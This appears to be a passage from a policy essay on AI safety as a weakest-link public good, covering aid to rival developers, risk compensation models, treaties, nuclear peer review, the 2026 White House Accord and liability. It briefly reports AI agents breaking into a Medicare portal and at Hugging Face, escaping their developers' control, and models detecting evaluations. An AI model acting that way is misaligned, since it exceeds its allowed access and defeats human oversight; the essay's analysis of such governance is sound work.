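North can gain much more by giving South a method than by paying for South's work. If North discovers and shares a technique that cuts South's cost from $10 billion to $4 billion a level, South will choose five levels without further help. North then pays only for its own fourth and fifth levels and gains $30 billion instead of $10 billion, minus the cost of sharing the technique. This is an example of Barbieri and Malueg's finding that lower costs for one player benefit everybody.

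The best form of help also depends on the aggregation rule. In *International Public Goods and the Case for Foreign Aid*, Jayaraman and Kanbur (1999) asked when a selfish donor should contribute to a public good itself and when it should give money to a poorer country. Under the weakest-link rule, the donor may want to do both. Under the sum rule, it should give money if the recipient can produce the good more cheaply, and otherwise contribute directly. Under the best-shot rule, it should give no money and contribute directly. The product rule is close to a sum when risks are small, so a donor should then compare the cost of reducing risk at home and abroad.

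Jayaraman and Kanbur regard vaccine research as a best-shot good and immunisation as a weakest-link good, which matches the distinction between discovering an alignment method and getting developers to adopt it. They also warn that free research may not suit the recipient's needs, or that the recipient may lack the capacity to use it. Many AI safeguards, for example, work only while the developer runs the model on its own servers. They would be of little use to a company that publishes its model's weights, because it can't monitor what people do with their copies after release.

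### Money or the thing itself?

Giving money is an expensive way to buy protection if the recipient spends most of it on something else. If South spent 20 cents of every extra dollar on care, North would have to give South $50 billion to raise South's care by one $10 billion level, then spend another $10 billion to match it. With an in-kind transfer, in which North supplies the care itself, raising both countries' care by one level seems to cost only $20 billion.

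But South can respond by doing less. If North supplies two levels of care in South before South has built any, South will add only one, because it wants three in total. North will have spent $20 billion, and the common level will still be three. As long as the recipient can cut its own contribution, a gift in kind has the same effect as a gift of money, a result economists call neutrality. In-kind help makes a difference if it exceeds what the recipient would have spent anyway, or if the recipient could not have bought it.

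Vicary and Sandler (2002), in *Weakest-link public goods*, compared giving money with giving help in kind. Lei and colleagues summarise the result as showing that money can leave both countries better off than help in kind when the countries are equally efficient at producing the good.

Lei and colleagues analysed a similar game in which the two countries differ only in wealth. If each wants to spend a share *a* of its wealth on the public good, the richer country gains from giving to the poorer one only when the poorer one has less than a/(1 + a) of their combined wealth. When *a* is two thirds, this threshold is 40%. If the poorer country has less than about 14% and help comes in kind, it contributes nothing and the richer one pays for both.

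They then tested the game on 140 students in New Zealand, who played in fixed pairs for 30 rounds. Each round, they divided 10 francs unequally between the two players in a pair. Players could give something to their partner before deciding how much to contribute to their own project. The smaller project set the common level, which in theory should have been 3 in every version. The table gives the average levels for the last 20 rounds.

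| Francs for the richer and the poorer player | Gifts of money | Gifts in kind |
|---|---|---|
| 6.25 and 3.75 | 2.42 | 2.20 |
| 8.25 and 1.75 | 2.46 | 2.77 |

In very unequal pairs, in-kind gifts worked better than money, because poorer players tended to keep some of the money. Money worked better in the more equal pairs, where both partners could afford to contribute and in-kind gifts more often left the two projects at different levels, wasting the excess in the higher one. When richer players could choose, they preferred in-kind gifts in both cases. In the more equal pairs they gave in kind 212 times out of 279, although giving money would have earned them more.

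Unlike the poorer student, a major AI power can afford tests and monitoring, so money from abroad would mostly replace its own spending. Giving it a new alignment method is different because the donor can copy the method at almost no cost, while the recipient might need years to find it. Vicary and Sandler's condition of equal efficiency then fails, so help in kind is the natural choice. This assumes that the rival doesn't already have a method that works.

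### Do careless developers lack methods or motives?

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, the research agenda that Casper and Mindermann led, concludes that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. It adds that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and ways to hold developers accountable. For some harms, such as sexual images of children, it says the science is comparatively mature and the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt it.

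For loss of control, though, the agenda lists basic methods that nobody has yet. Researchers need tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested, and ways to check the AI systems that companies increasingly use to supervise other AI systems. A careless developer may therefore be ignoring the methods that exist, but no careful developer can yet give it the missing ones that would matter most.

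Safety ratings show the same pattern. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine developers on 37 indicators, using a scale from A+ to F. The last two columns show each company's grades for its safety framework and its preparation for existential risks.

| Developer | Home | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
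| Anthropic | US | C+ | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | US | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | UK and US | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | US | D | D+ | C− | F |
| Z.ai | China | D | D− | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D− | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | US | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | China | D | F | F | F |
| Mistral | France | no grade | F | F | F |

Hinton imagined a country that had found a good way to prevent an AI takeover. No developer scores above D+ for existential safety, so by that measure none is close to having such a method.

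The grades also suggest that access to methods explains little of the difference between companies. xAI can read the same papers as Anthropic and OpenAI and hire from the same pool of American engineers, but it received an F, below two of the Chinese companies. Four companies' grades fell between winter and summer. They are unlikely to have lost the knowledge needed to run safety tests, although the reviewers may have become stricter. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, which a company can keep without any new technique.

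The index is only a rough measure of how careful a company is. Ten of its indicators concern how much information a company shares, so a careful but secretive developer would score badly. This may be unfair to some of the Chinese companies, which have rarely published safety reports.

Thorbecke (2026) describes how that has begun to change in *The AI arms race has a new front*. She cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and September 2026, which found that developers provided safety reports for only 3.6% of them. Then, within a few weeks, Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model, including outside tests for the most serious risks. DeepSeek hired outsiders to assess whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control, and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of its newest model. Thorbecke attributes the shift to debates abroad and growing pressure at home, where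 officials have announced plans for a law covering the whole life cycle of AI. She doesn't mention any new method, from the West or elsewhere. If companies can improve this quickly when the pressure on them changes, they probably lacked motivation rather than knowledge.

However, a developer's willingness to take a precaution depends partly on its price. South refused a fourth level of care at $10 billion but would have bought it at $4 billion. An outsider who looked only at South's behaviour might have concluded that it did not care about safety, and missed the one gift that would have worked. For a rival that already knows how to be careful, the most useful gift may be a cheaper or faster way of taking familiar precautions, such as testing a model in days instead of weeks.

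### What else would the rival gain?

A method that makes a system easier to control may also make it more useful, which Blomquist and colleagues called the safety-capability paradox. A donor then has to judge whether the protection it gains from sharing the method outweighs the advantage it gives its rival.

Suppose a method would cut the risk at Cedar, the careless company from the earlier examples, from 20% to 10%. Under the product rule, this would lower the joint risk by 9.7 percentage points. Suppose also that the method would improve Cedar's products or its government's weapons enough to cost the donor's country $50 billion.

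| What a disaster would cost the donor's country | Value of the lower risk to that country | Worth giving at a cost of $50 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $9.7 billion | No |
| $1,000 billion | $97 billion | Yes |
| $50,000 billion, for extinction | $4,850 billion | Yes |

Two officials can agree about how well a method works and how much it would help the rival, but still disagree about giving it away. One may expect the damage from losing control of an AI to stay mostly in the state that built it, while the other fears extinction. If extinction is a real possibility, the donor should accept a large competitive loss.

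The figures in the table hold only if the method does not otherwise change how dangerous Cedar's systems are. If it also made them capable enough to double the underlying risk, Cedar's risk would return to 20%, and the donor would have paid $50 billion without reducing it.

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, looked for research that rivals could share at the least risk. They considered whether cooperation would advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than the donor, reveal sensitive information, or let the rival sabotage the work, for example by hiding a back door in shared software. They cite training on human feedback as a safety technique that also improves performance. They found two areas particularly suitable: ways of verifying what others are doing with AI, and shared protocols.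 There is a similar precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. These were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. But neither verification nor shared protocols are methods for aligning a system, so the safest things to share do not include what Hinton had in mind.

### Will the rival spend its extra safety on speed?

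People often take more risks when something makes them safer, as a driver with better brakes may drive faster. This behavior, called risk compensation, could cancel or even reverse the benefit of a safety method.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states competing to be the first to successfully use a risky technology, such as an AI weapon. In every round, each state can wait, use the most powerful version it can build, or, once it knows enough, use a weaker version that it understands better. Using the most powerful version improves a state's odds of winning but raises the chance of a disaster that would hurt both states. Both learn over time, and a state that completely masters the technology can use it without danger. Enmity measures how bad losing is compared with a disaster, as in Armstrong and colleagues' race.

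This example uses the settings from Stafford and colleagues' charts, with one state ahead at the start. If safety research lowers the risk of disaster from 25% to 15% each time a state uses its most powerful version, the chance that the race ends in disaster changes as follows.

| Enmity | Risk per use is 25% | Risk per use is 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4% | 16% |
| 0.6 | 27% | 16% |

The same advance makes disaster four times as likely between mild rivals but considerably less likely between bitter ones. At an enmity of 0.3 and a risk of 25%, both states wait, and if the one behind catches up, they use only the weaker version. When the research lowers the risk to 15%, both use their most powerful version immediately. At an enmity of 0.6, they were already doing this, so the research only makes it less dangerous.

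Added safety is least likely to tempt anyone into new risks when the rivals are bitter enemies, which is also when governments are most reluctant to help each other. Stafford and colleagues conclude that researchers should sometimes hold back small improvements until they can offer a large one. In the low-enmity example, the improvement would have to be very large, because even a risk of 6% per use would leave the chance of disaster at about 6%.

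The size of the effect depends on the model. In Gan's model, faster work by the labs cancelled only about a quarter of the benefit of more productive safety research. Those labs were already racing hard, whereas the mild rivals in Stafford and colleagues' model had been holding back because the technology was dangerous. A donor should therefore ask what the rival would do if it feared an accident less. Alibaba, for instance, has kept its more powerful flagship AI model closed, according to Thorbecke. If it did so for safety reasons, a method that made publication seem safe could lead it to publish.

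The model also weakens the objection that a safety method might help a rival catch up. A state that is behind but still has a chance of winning may gamble on a technology it barely understands, especially if it hates to lose. If it catches up, it can compete with a weaker version that it understands better. When enmity is high and the weaker version works fairly well, Stafford and colleagues find that a close race can be safer than an unequal one. They caution against treating this as a general reason to help the state that is behind, because reducing the enmity may work better.

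In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) make a more radical argument, which would count against giving safety methods to anyone. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would only delay the fall until she is higher up, so giving it to her turns a broken ankle into a death. By the same reasoning, AI safety measures do harm if three main premises are true: a serious failure will happen sooner or later, failures get worse as systems become more powerful, and safety measures postpone the first failure until systems are more powerful.

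Safety measures may prevent the failure altogether instead of postponing it. Suppose that without the method an early failure is certain and would cost $100 billion, while with the method any failure would come later and cost $1,000 billion. If the later failure is also certain, sharing the method makes the loss ten times larger. But if the chance of failure falls to 5%, the expected loss is only $50 billion, and sharing is worthwhile as long as that chance is below 10%. Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety always depends on fallible people and equipment, that each step towards perfection is harder than the last, and that even a brief period in which safety measures fall behind the danger could be catastrophic. These are good reasons to doubt that anyone can make powerful AI perfectly safe forever, but they don't show that failure is certain during the years in which a particular method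 would matter.

Two other replies start from the premise that a failure will come. The first is that people can limit the damage, which is a reason to give a rival things such as better containment and shutdown methods. The second is that people can learn from the first failure and benefit from AI in the meantime. The break-in at Hugging Face gives the second reply some support. It happened at a company with one of the higher safety grades, so safety work had not postponed every failure until the stakes were enormous, and OpenAI improved its monitoring as a result.

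Cappelen and colleagues also concede in a footnote that once a climber is high enough for a fall to be fatal, climbing higher may not make the fall worse. Similarly, if a rival's systems could already cause human extinction, there would be little to lose by giving it alignment methods. Their argument is strongest against modest alignment improvements to systems that can still do only limited damage, because an early accident with such a system might serve as a warning.

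### Help that the rival can count on

In the first example, South paid for three levels of care before North offered to add two more. If South expects the offer, it can do better by paying for none. North's best response is then to pay for five levels in both countries, which costs $100 billion and is worth $155 billion to North.

| | North's net gain | South's net gain |
|---|---|---|
| North never helps | $75 billion | $12 billion |
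| South builds three levels and North adds two | $85 billion | $25 billion |
| South builds nothing and North pays for everything | $55 billion | $55 billion |

North's willingness to help has left it $20 billion worse off than if it had been unable to help. It can threaten to leave South unprotected, but South won't believe the threat, because carrying it out would cost North $55 billion. Economists call a similar problem in foreign aid the Samaritan's dilemma. A donor who cares about the recipient can't bring itself to withhold help when the recipient breaks its promises. Jayaraman and Kanbur suspect the problem may be even worse when donors care only about the consequences for themselves. A shared danger of extinction would be an extreme case of this.

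Giving a method is less open to this abuse than paying for precautions. South would still have to run the tests and delay its own releases, and it couldn't make North do either by refusing. But South could stop looking for methods of its own. In the earlier example of three research teams, the chance that somebody finds a method would fall from 66% to 30% if two waited for the third. Hinton's proposal that every country do its own research and share the results would avoid this loss, provided that countries kept paying for research they expected to get free from others.

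A donor could also ask for something in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a deal in which a leading state shares some of its discoveries and the follower agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. Regular cash payments would fail because the follower would know that the leader would stop paying once it was too far ahead to catch. Shared knowledge keeps the follower close enough to resume the race, so the leader has a lasting reason to honor the deal. When the prize for winning is large, the deal works only if the gap between the two states is neither too small nor too large.

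Stafford and Trager's historical model is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear power and agree not to build bombs. About 40 countries could make nuclear weapons, and nine have. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that protection by nuclear-armed allies also helped keep that number low, and that critics say the civilian help spreads knowledge useful for weapons.

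Alignment methods would make a poor bargaining chip in such a deal, because a donor that wants its rival's systems to be safe can't credibly threaten to withhold the methods. The donor should instead offer something that the rival wants and that it could credibly withhold, such as useful civilian technology, and ask for restraint that it can check. If a method adds little capability and doesn't encourage developers to take new risks, the simplest course is to publish it. It would then reach careless developers at home and abroad, and no government would have to decide which of them deserved it.

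## What else could raise the lowest level of care, and who should pay?

A careless developer may ignore even a published safety method. Governments and other companies could also agree on a minimum standard, send inspectors, punish carelessness, reduce the number of frontier developers (those building the most capable systems), or slow everyone down. How much each measure helps depends on how the developers' risks combine.

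### Which measures work under which rule

Alder, Birch and Cedar, the three companies from the earlier examples, have risks of 1%, 2% and 20%. The table shows how several measures would affect the joint risk.

| Measure | Joint risk under the product rule | Joint risk under a strict minimum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 20% |
| Alder and Birch halve their risks, and Cedar refuses | 21.2% | 20% |
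| A standard limits every company to a 2% risk | 4.9% | 2% |
| Cedar stops building frontier systems | 3.0% | 2% |
| Alder stops building frontier systems | 21.6% | 20% |
| All three slow down, which halves each company's risk | 11.3% | 10% |

A minimum standard works under both rules if Cedar obeys it. The case for a standard is strongest under the weakest-link rule, while under the best-shot rule it would waste money. A standard can also make careful companies complacent. If Alder decided that 2% was good enough and let its risk double, the joint risk would be 5.9% instead of 4.9%, still far below 22.4%.

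Inspection shows the other developers whether Cedar is keeping its word, though it doesn't make any system safer by itself. Inspection has to be most reliable when a single lapse can ruin everyone. Suppose five developers each have one serious lapse, and inspectors have a 95% chance of finding each one. They will find all five only 77% of the time. A missed lapse would remove only part of the protection under the sum rule, but under the weakest-link rule it could cancel everything the other developers had done.

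On Hirshleifer's island, nobody needs to fine a landowner for building a low dike, because the risk of flooding his own land is enough to deter him. Penalties become necessary under the product rule, where some of the harm falls on others without making their own care useless, and in a race, where carelessness can be profitable. In the earlier contest for a $900 billion market, a company that skipped its tests while the others ran theirs gained $105 billion on average. A penalty would have to be at least that large, or $210 billion if inspectors caught only half of the companies that skipped tests.

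Few courts would impose a fine that large, so exclusion may work better. Nobody can keep a careless developer from benefiting from a world without disasters, but governments can deny that developer chips, cloud computing and customers. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on gases that damage the ozone layer, used this approach by restricting trade in those gases with countries that had not joined.

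Having fewer developers helps most under the product rule, because each one adds to the risk, but the benefit depends greatly on which one leaves. A careless company is more likely to survive a race, so competition alone may drive out a more careful one. In the earlier example of three research teams, losing one would also lower the chance that anyone finds a safety method from 66% to 51%. The remaining companies would have more power over a technology that could reshape the economy.

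A joint slowdown helps if the danger comes from capabilities advancing faster than safety research, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The weakest link is then whichever capable developer refuses to slow down. If only the careful companies slow down, a careless one may take the lead.

### Paying the least willing country to join

All of these measures work only if Cedar cooperates or somebody can force it to. No world government exists to force states, so economists ask which treaties countries would join and stay in out of self-interest. *Public good agreements under the weakest-link technology* (Caparrós and Finus, 2020) examines this question for weakest-link goods.

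Identical countries don't need a treaty if they can coordinate. Countries that differ could gain from one, but the country that wants the lowest level of care has no reason to sign unless it is paid. Caparrós and Finus find that paying such countries can make an agreement worthwhile and stable, depending on how the countries differ.

In the example of North and South, South stops at three levels of care, and North would like more. Suppose a third country, Centre, has the same costs and benefits as North. Going from three levels to six would leave North and Centre each $39 billion better off and South $15 billion worse off. If North and Centre each paid South half of its loss, they would still gain $31.5 billion each.

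But Centre can do better by refusing to sign. North would still pay South the whole $15 billion, because that leaves North with a gain of $24 billion, and Centre would get its $39 billion without paying South anything. North has the same incentive to leave the payment to Centre. Under the weakest-link rule, no country can free ride on a neighbour's care, but the countries that want more care can free ride on one another's payments to the country that wants less. Here the world still reaches six levels of care, because either country gains enough to pay South alone. If no country did, a dispute over who should pay could leave everyone at three.

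Sandler, in work with Arce and other economists, argues that when contributions add up, an international institution mainly has to discourage free riding. For a weakest-link good, it has to bring the weakest members up to the level of the rest, for example with money, training or equipment. This advice suits a member that wants to do better but lacks the means. The least careful AI developer may be rich but unwilling to take more care, and aid would then do little.

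In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett uses the campaign to eradicate smallpox to explain why the last country matters so much. As long as the virus circulated anywhere, every other country had to keep vaccinating its people or risk an outbreak. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. The final campaign cost about $300 million over more than a decade. International donors paid roughly a third of that, and they soon saved far more than they had given because they could stop vaccinating at home.

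Eradicating a disease becomes more attractive as it nears completion. Once every other country has eliminated the disease, stopping it in the last one brings the whole benefit at once, so the others have a strong reason to pay. The last country usually has a reason to finish too, because it can then stop vaccinating. But one region can still undo years of work. In 2003, several states in northern Nigeria suspended polio vaccination because of rumours about the vaccine, and the virus spread from Nigeria to about 20 countries that had been free of it.

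Developers would have to keep their AI systems under control for as long as anyone could build a dangerous one, whereas countries could stop paying for smallpox vaccines once the disease was eradicated. A donor that paid the least careful developer to improve might therefore have to keep paying every year. New developers could also appear at any time, and any of them could be the weakest link.

### How nuclear operators police one another

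Nuclear power companies have dealt with part of this problem without a treaty. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. Chernobyl convinced operators elsewhere that they needed something similar. In May 1989, companies from both sides of the Cold War met in Moscow and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which now includes nearly every commercial nuclear operator.

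WANO's main tool is the peer review. A team of experienced staff from other operators spends a few weeks at a plant, watches people work, compares what it sees with the industry's best practice, and tells the managers in confidence what they should fix. WANO can't fine an operator or close a reactor.

Companies accepted this partly because they had seen one operator's accident threaten them all. Joseph Rees, a political scientist who studied INPO, called his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*. A meltdown anywhere could turn voters and regulators against every nuclear plant, even the best-run. The industry's reputation was therefore close to a weakest-link good, although most of the radiation would fall near the plant that failed.

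Helping another operator also cost little. Most operators sold electricity in separate territories, so an American company lost no customers by showing a Ukrainian one how to train its staff. American operators also had a direct financial interest in each other's safety. Since 1975, federal law has required every reactor operator to contribute to compensation if an accident at any reactor costs more than that plant's own insurance covers. INPO's grades also affect what operators pay for some of their insurance.

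Finally, the American inspectors had the backing of a regulator that could close plants. In 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had been criticising the plant for years, with little effect. In early 1988, INPO's president sent the owner's board a letter harshly assessing the company's management, and the company's two top executives soon left. By then the plant had been closed for months, so it is hard to know how much the letter would have achieved without the regulator.

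WANO did not prevent the accident at Fukushima in 2011, although the plant's owner was a member. Afterwards, members agreed to more frequent reviews and began to examine how well a plant could limit the damage from an accident as well as prevent one. The reviews are still confidential, which encourages operators to be frank but makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the operators have fixed the problems.

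Peer review was not enough for some of the reactors that worried Western governments most. Lithuania, Bulgaria and Slovakia closed eight Soviet-designed reactors because the European Union made this a condition of membership, and the EU paid much of the cost of decommissioning them. The EU could credibly threaten to exclude the three countries from membership, which they valued, and the transfer made closure affordable.

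AI companies share the operators' fear of being blamed for someone else's accident, but they compete with each other much more directly. An engineer from Birch who spent three weeks inside Alder could learn secrets worth billions. Independent reviewers would reduce this problem. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, which shows that companies can let outsiders in. It is harder to reproduce a regulator that can shut down a careless developer and a membership that includes every developer that matters.

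### Who is bound in late 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of oversight that each company should set up:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and prevent it from getting into other people's systems.
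- A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The Accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. In December, the White House announced that the companies would hire their outside auditors by the end of the month and had set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). These deadlines are useful because outsiders can easily see whether a company has met them.

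The Accord's signatories are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, all of them American (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #83*). Four of the nine developers that the Future of Life Institute grades for safety did not sign (Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral). But xAI, one of the three with an overall grade of F, did sign, so the Accord covers more than the companies that were already fairly careful.

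An agreement can cover a careless company without binding it. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that companies remain free to decide the scope and scale of their own oversight. A company that wants an easy audit can therefore define a narrow one. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, adds that no public authority receives the reports or can impose sanctions. House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of consequences for companies that break the agreement but did not specify them.

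Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, sees the agreement more favourably, as a step towards a standard for self-regulation, though one that leaves questions open. That is a reasonable hope, since INPO also began as a voluntary body. However, INPO was backed by a strong regulator from the start, and its members weren't racing one another. Gan finds that the Accord leaves the AI race unchanged.

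Three of the signatories want to go further by creating a standards body. OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working on one with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). They hope to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). The body would set rules for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors, but its enforcement powers are still unclear (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026).

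Its model is FINRA, the organisation through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under a government agency's supervision. FINRA can fine a firm or expel it, and expulsion is a serious threat because federal law requires nearly every firm that sells securities to the public to be a member. Without a similar law, a careless AI developer could stay out of the new body or leave when its rules became inconvenient.

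The planned body would also start with the developers that least need to improve, since its three founders have the three highest safety grades of the nine developers. According to 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, Meta and many developers of open models are expected to fall outside the first round of assessments, although they could come under the standards later if their models become capable enough. The White House had earlier considered a body run jointly with the government, but that plan stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed it.

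Laws can reach companies that would never adopt safety measures voluntarily. California's frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how California applies the law could affect AI policy far beyond the state. But the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about a hundred-thousandth of what a company gained by skipping its tests in the race for the $900 billion market. Because the fine is so small, the law works mainly by making carelessness public.

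Australia is planning stronger duties for frontier developers because an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, its public health insurance system, in June 2026. According to *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers* (Mills, 2026), the government announced in November that it would create an AI safety regulator and require rapid incident reports and independent evaluations. It expects to legislate in early 2027 and has yet to set the penalties. A country that builds no frontier systems can use access to its market to impose such duties, but only on developers that want customers there.

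The most important gap is between the United States and China. Axios reported in September 2026 that the two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for incidents. The channel could make either country less likely to mistake the other's uncontrolled agents for a deliberate attack, but it doesn't require any developer to take precautions. Within days of the White House signing, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). He endorsed "joint guardrails" in November, but without details, so neither country has yet secured a binding commitment that covers the other's least careful developer.

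Company leaders have called for a slower pace. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. The same month, OpenAI's Sam Altman told the UN Security Council that his company would slow down, as Stan notes. In November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks.

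Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. This is roughly what we should expect when one company slows down and the others can keep going. Anthropic gives something up by delaying, so the delay is better evidence of sincerity than a speech, and it may make a joint slowdown easier to negotiate. But Anthropic has the highest safety grade of the nine developers, and its delay doesn't restrict the company with the lowest.

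### Who owes what

Auditors, inspectors and delays cost money. Calling control over AI a global public good may suggest that everybody should share the cost, though only a few companies and states are creating the danger. Blomquist and colleagues worried about this blurring of responsibility. This framing could also burden poorer countries. A government with no AI developers might have to take money from its clinics and schools to set up a regulator, protect its networks and report incidents.

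Görgen also objects that companies whose agents escaped their control are now writing the rules, while most of the world is absent from the meetings. OpenAI learned of the Medicare break-in in August but did not notify the Australian government until 10 September. Australia is a rich ally of the United States and still waited weeks, so a poorer country could hardly count on better treatment.

These are good objections to charging everyone the same amount, but they don't show that control over AI isn't a public good. A few developers can be liable for a danger that all countries have reason to reduce. Similarly, everyone downstream benefits when a factory stops polluting a river, but the factory still owes them a clean river.

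Who pays also affects how careful developers will be. In the earlier example, a $5 billion precaution was worth only $2 billion to the builder state. Foreign governments could contribute the missing $3 billion, or the law could make the developer pay the full $5 billion. Either way, the world gets the same protection this year. But expecting foreign money gives a developer a reason to neglect precautions until the money arrives, and making the developer pay removes that reason.

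Making developers pay is therefore the better starting point. Görgen reports that a legal advocacy group has already sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. But lawsuits after the fact work poorly for very large disasters. Nobody would be left to sue after an extinction, and even if people survive, a company's owners can't lose more than the company is worth. If a company worth $200 billion could cause $2,000 billion of damage, cutting the risk by one percentage point would be worth $20 billion to the world but only $2 billion to the owners.

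The law therefore has to make carelessness expensive before anything goes wrong, through fines, compulsory insurance or licences that a government can withdraw. The American nuclear industry's shared compensation fund is also worth copying. If every frontier developer owed part of the damage from any other's accident, Alder would have a financial reason to report Cedar's shortcuts. This would be somewhat unfair to Alder, which might have to pay for a disaster it had done its best to prevent, but Alder already risks being harmed by such a disaster, which would be worse than having to pay for it.

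Liability is weakest across borders. American and Chinese courts can't easily collect damages from each other's companies, and a government may shield a developer it regards as a national asset. Other countries may then have to choose between paying for a precaution that someone else owes them and going without it. If they pay, they aren't accepting the blame, and they can still seek reimbursement from whoever owed the precaution.

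Poorer countries could become weak links in a different way, if copies of a misaligned system survived on computers there because nobody had the staff to find and remove them. Sandler's advice fits this case, because these countries would be willing to help but short of money. The states that built the system should pay for detection there because they created the danger, and they would also be protecting themselves.

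Countries would need a formula for sharing common costs, such as an international inspectorate. The United Nations divides its regular budget mainly by national income, with a minimum share of 0.001% and a maximum of 22%. Under the same formula, if an inspectorate cost $1 billion a year, the poorest members would each pay $10,000 and the United States up to $220 million. A levy on frontier developers, perhaps in proportion to the computing power they use for training, would be fairer still, because countries without such developers would pay nothing. The largest AI companies could afford it, since they spend tens of billions of dollars a year on data centres.

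Countries that pay little or nothing should still have a say, since their people have as much to lose from a strict loss of control as anyone. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear material around the world, lets all its members elect most of its 35-seat board, with seats reserved for each region. Under the Accord, by contrast, the auditors report to the companies' boards.
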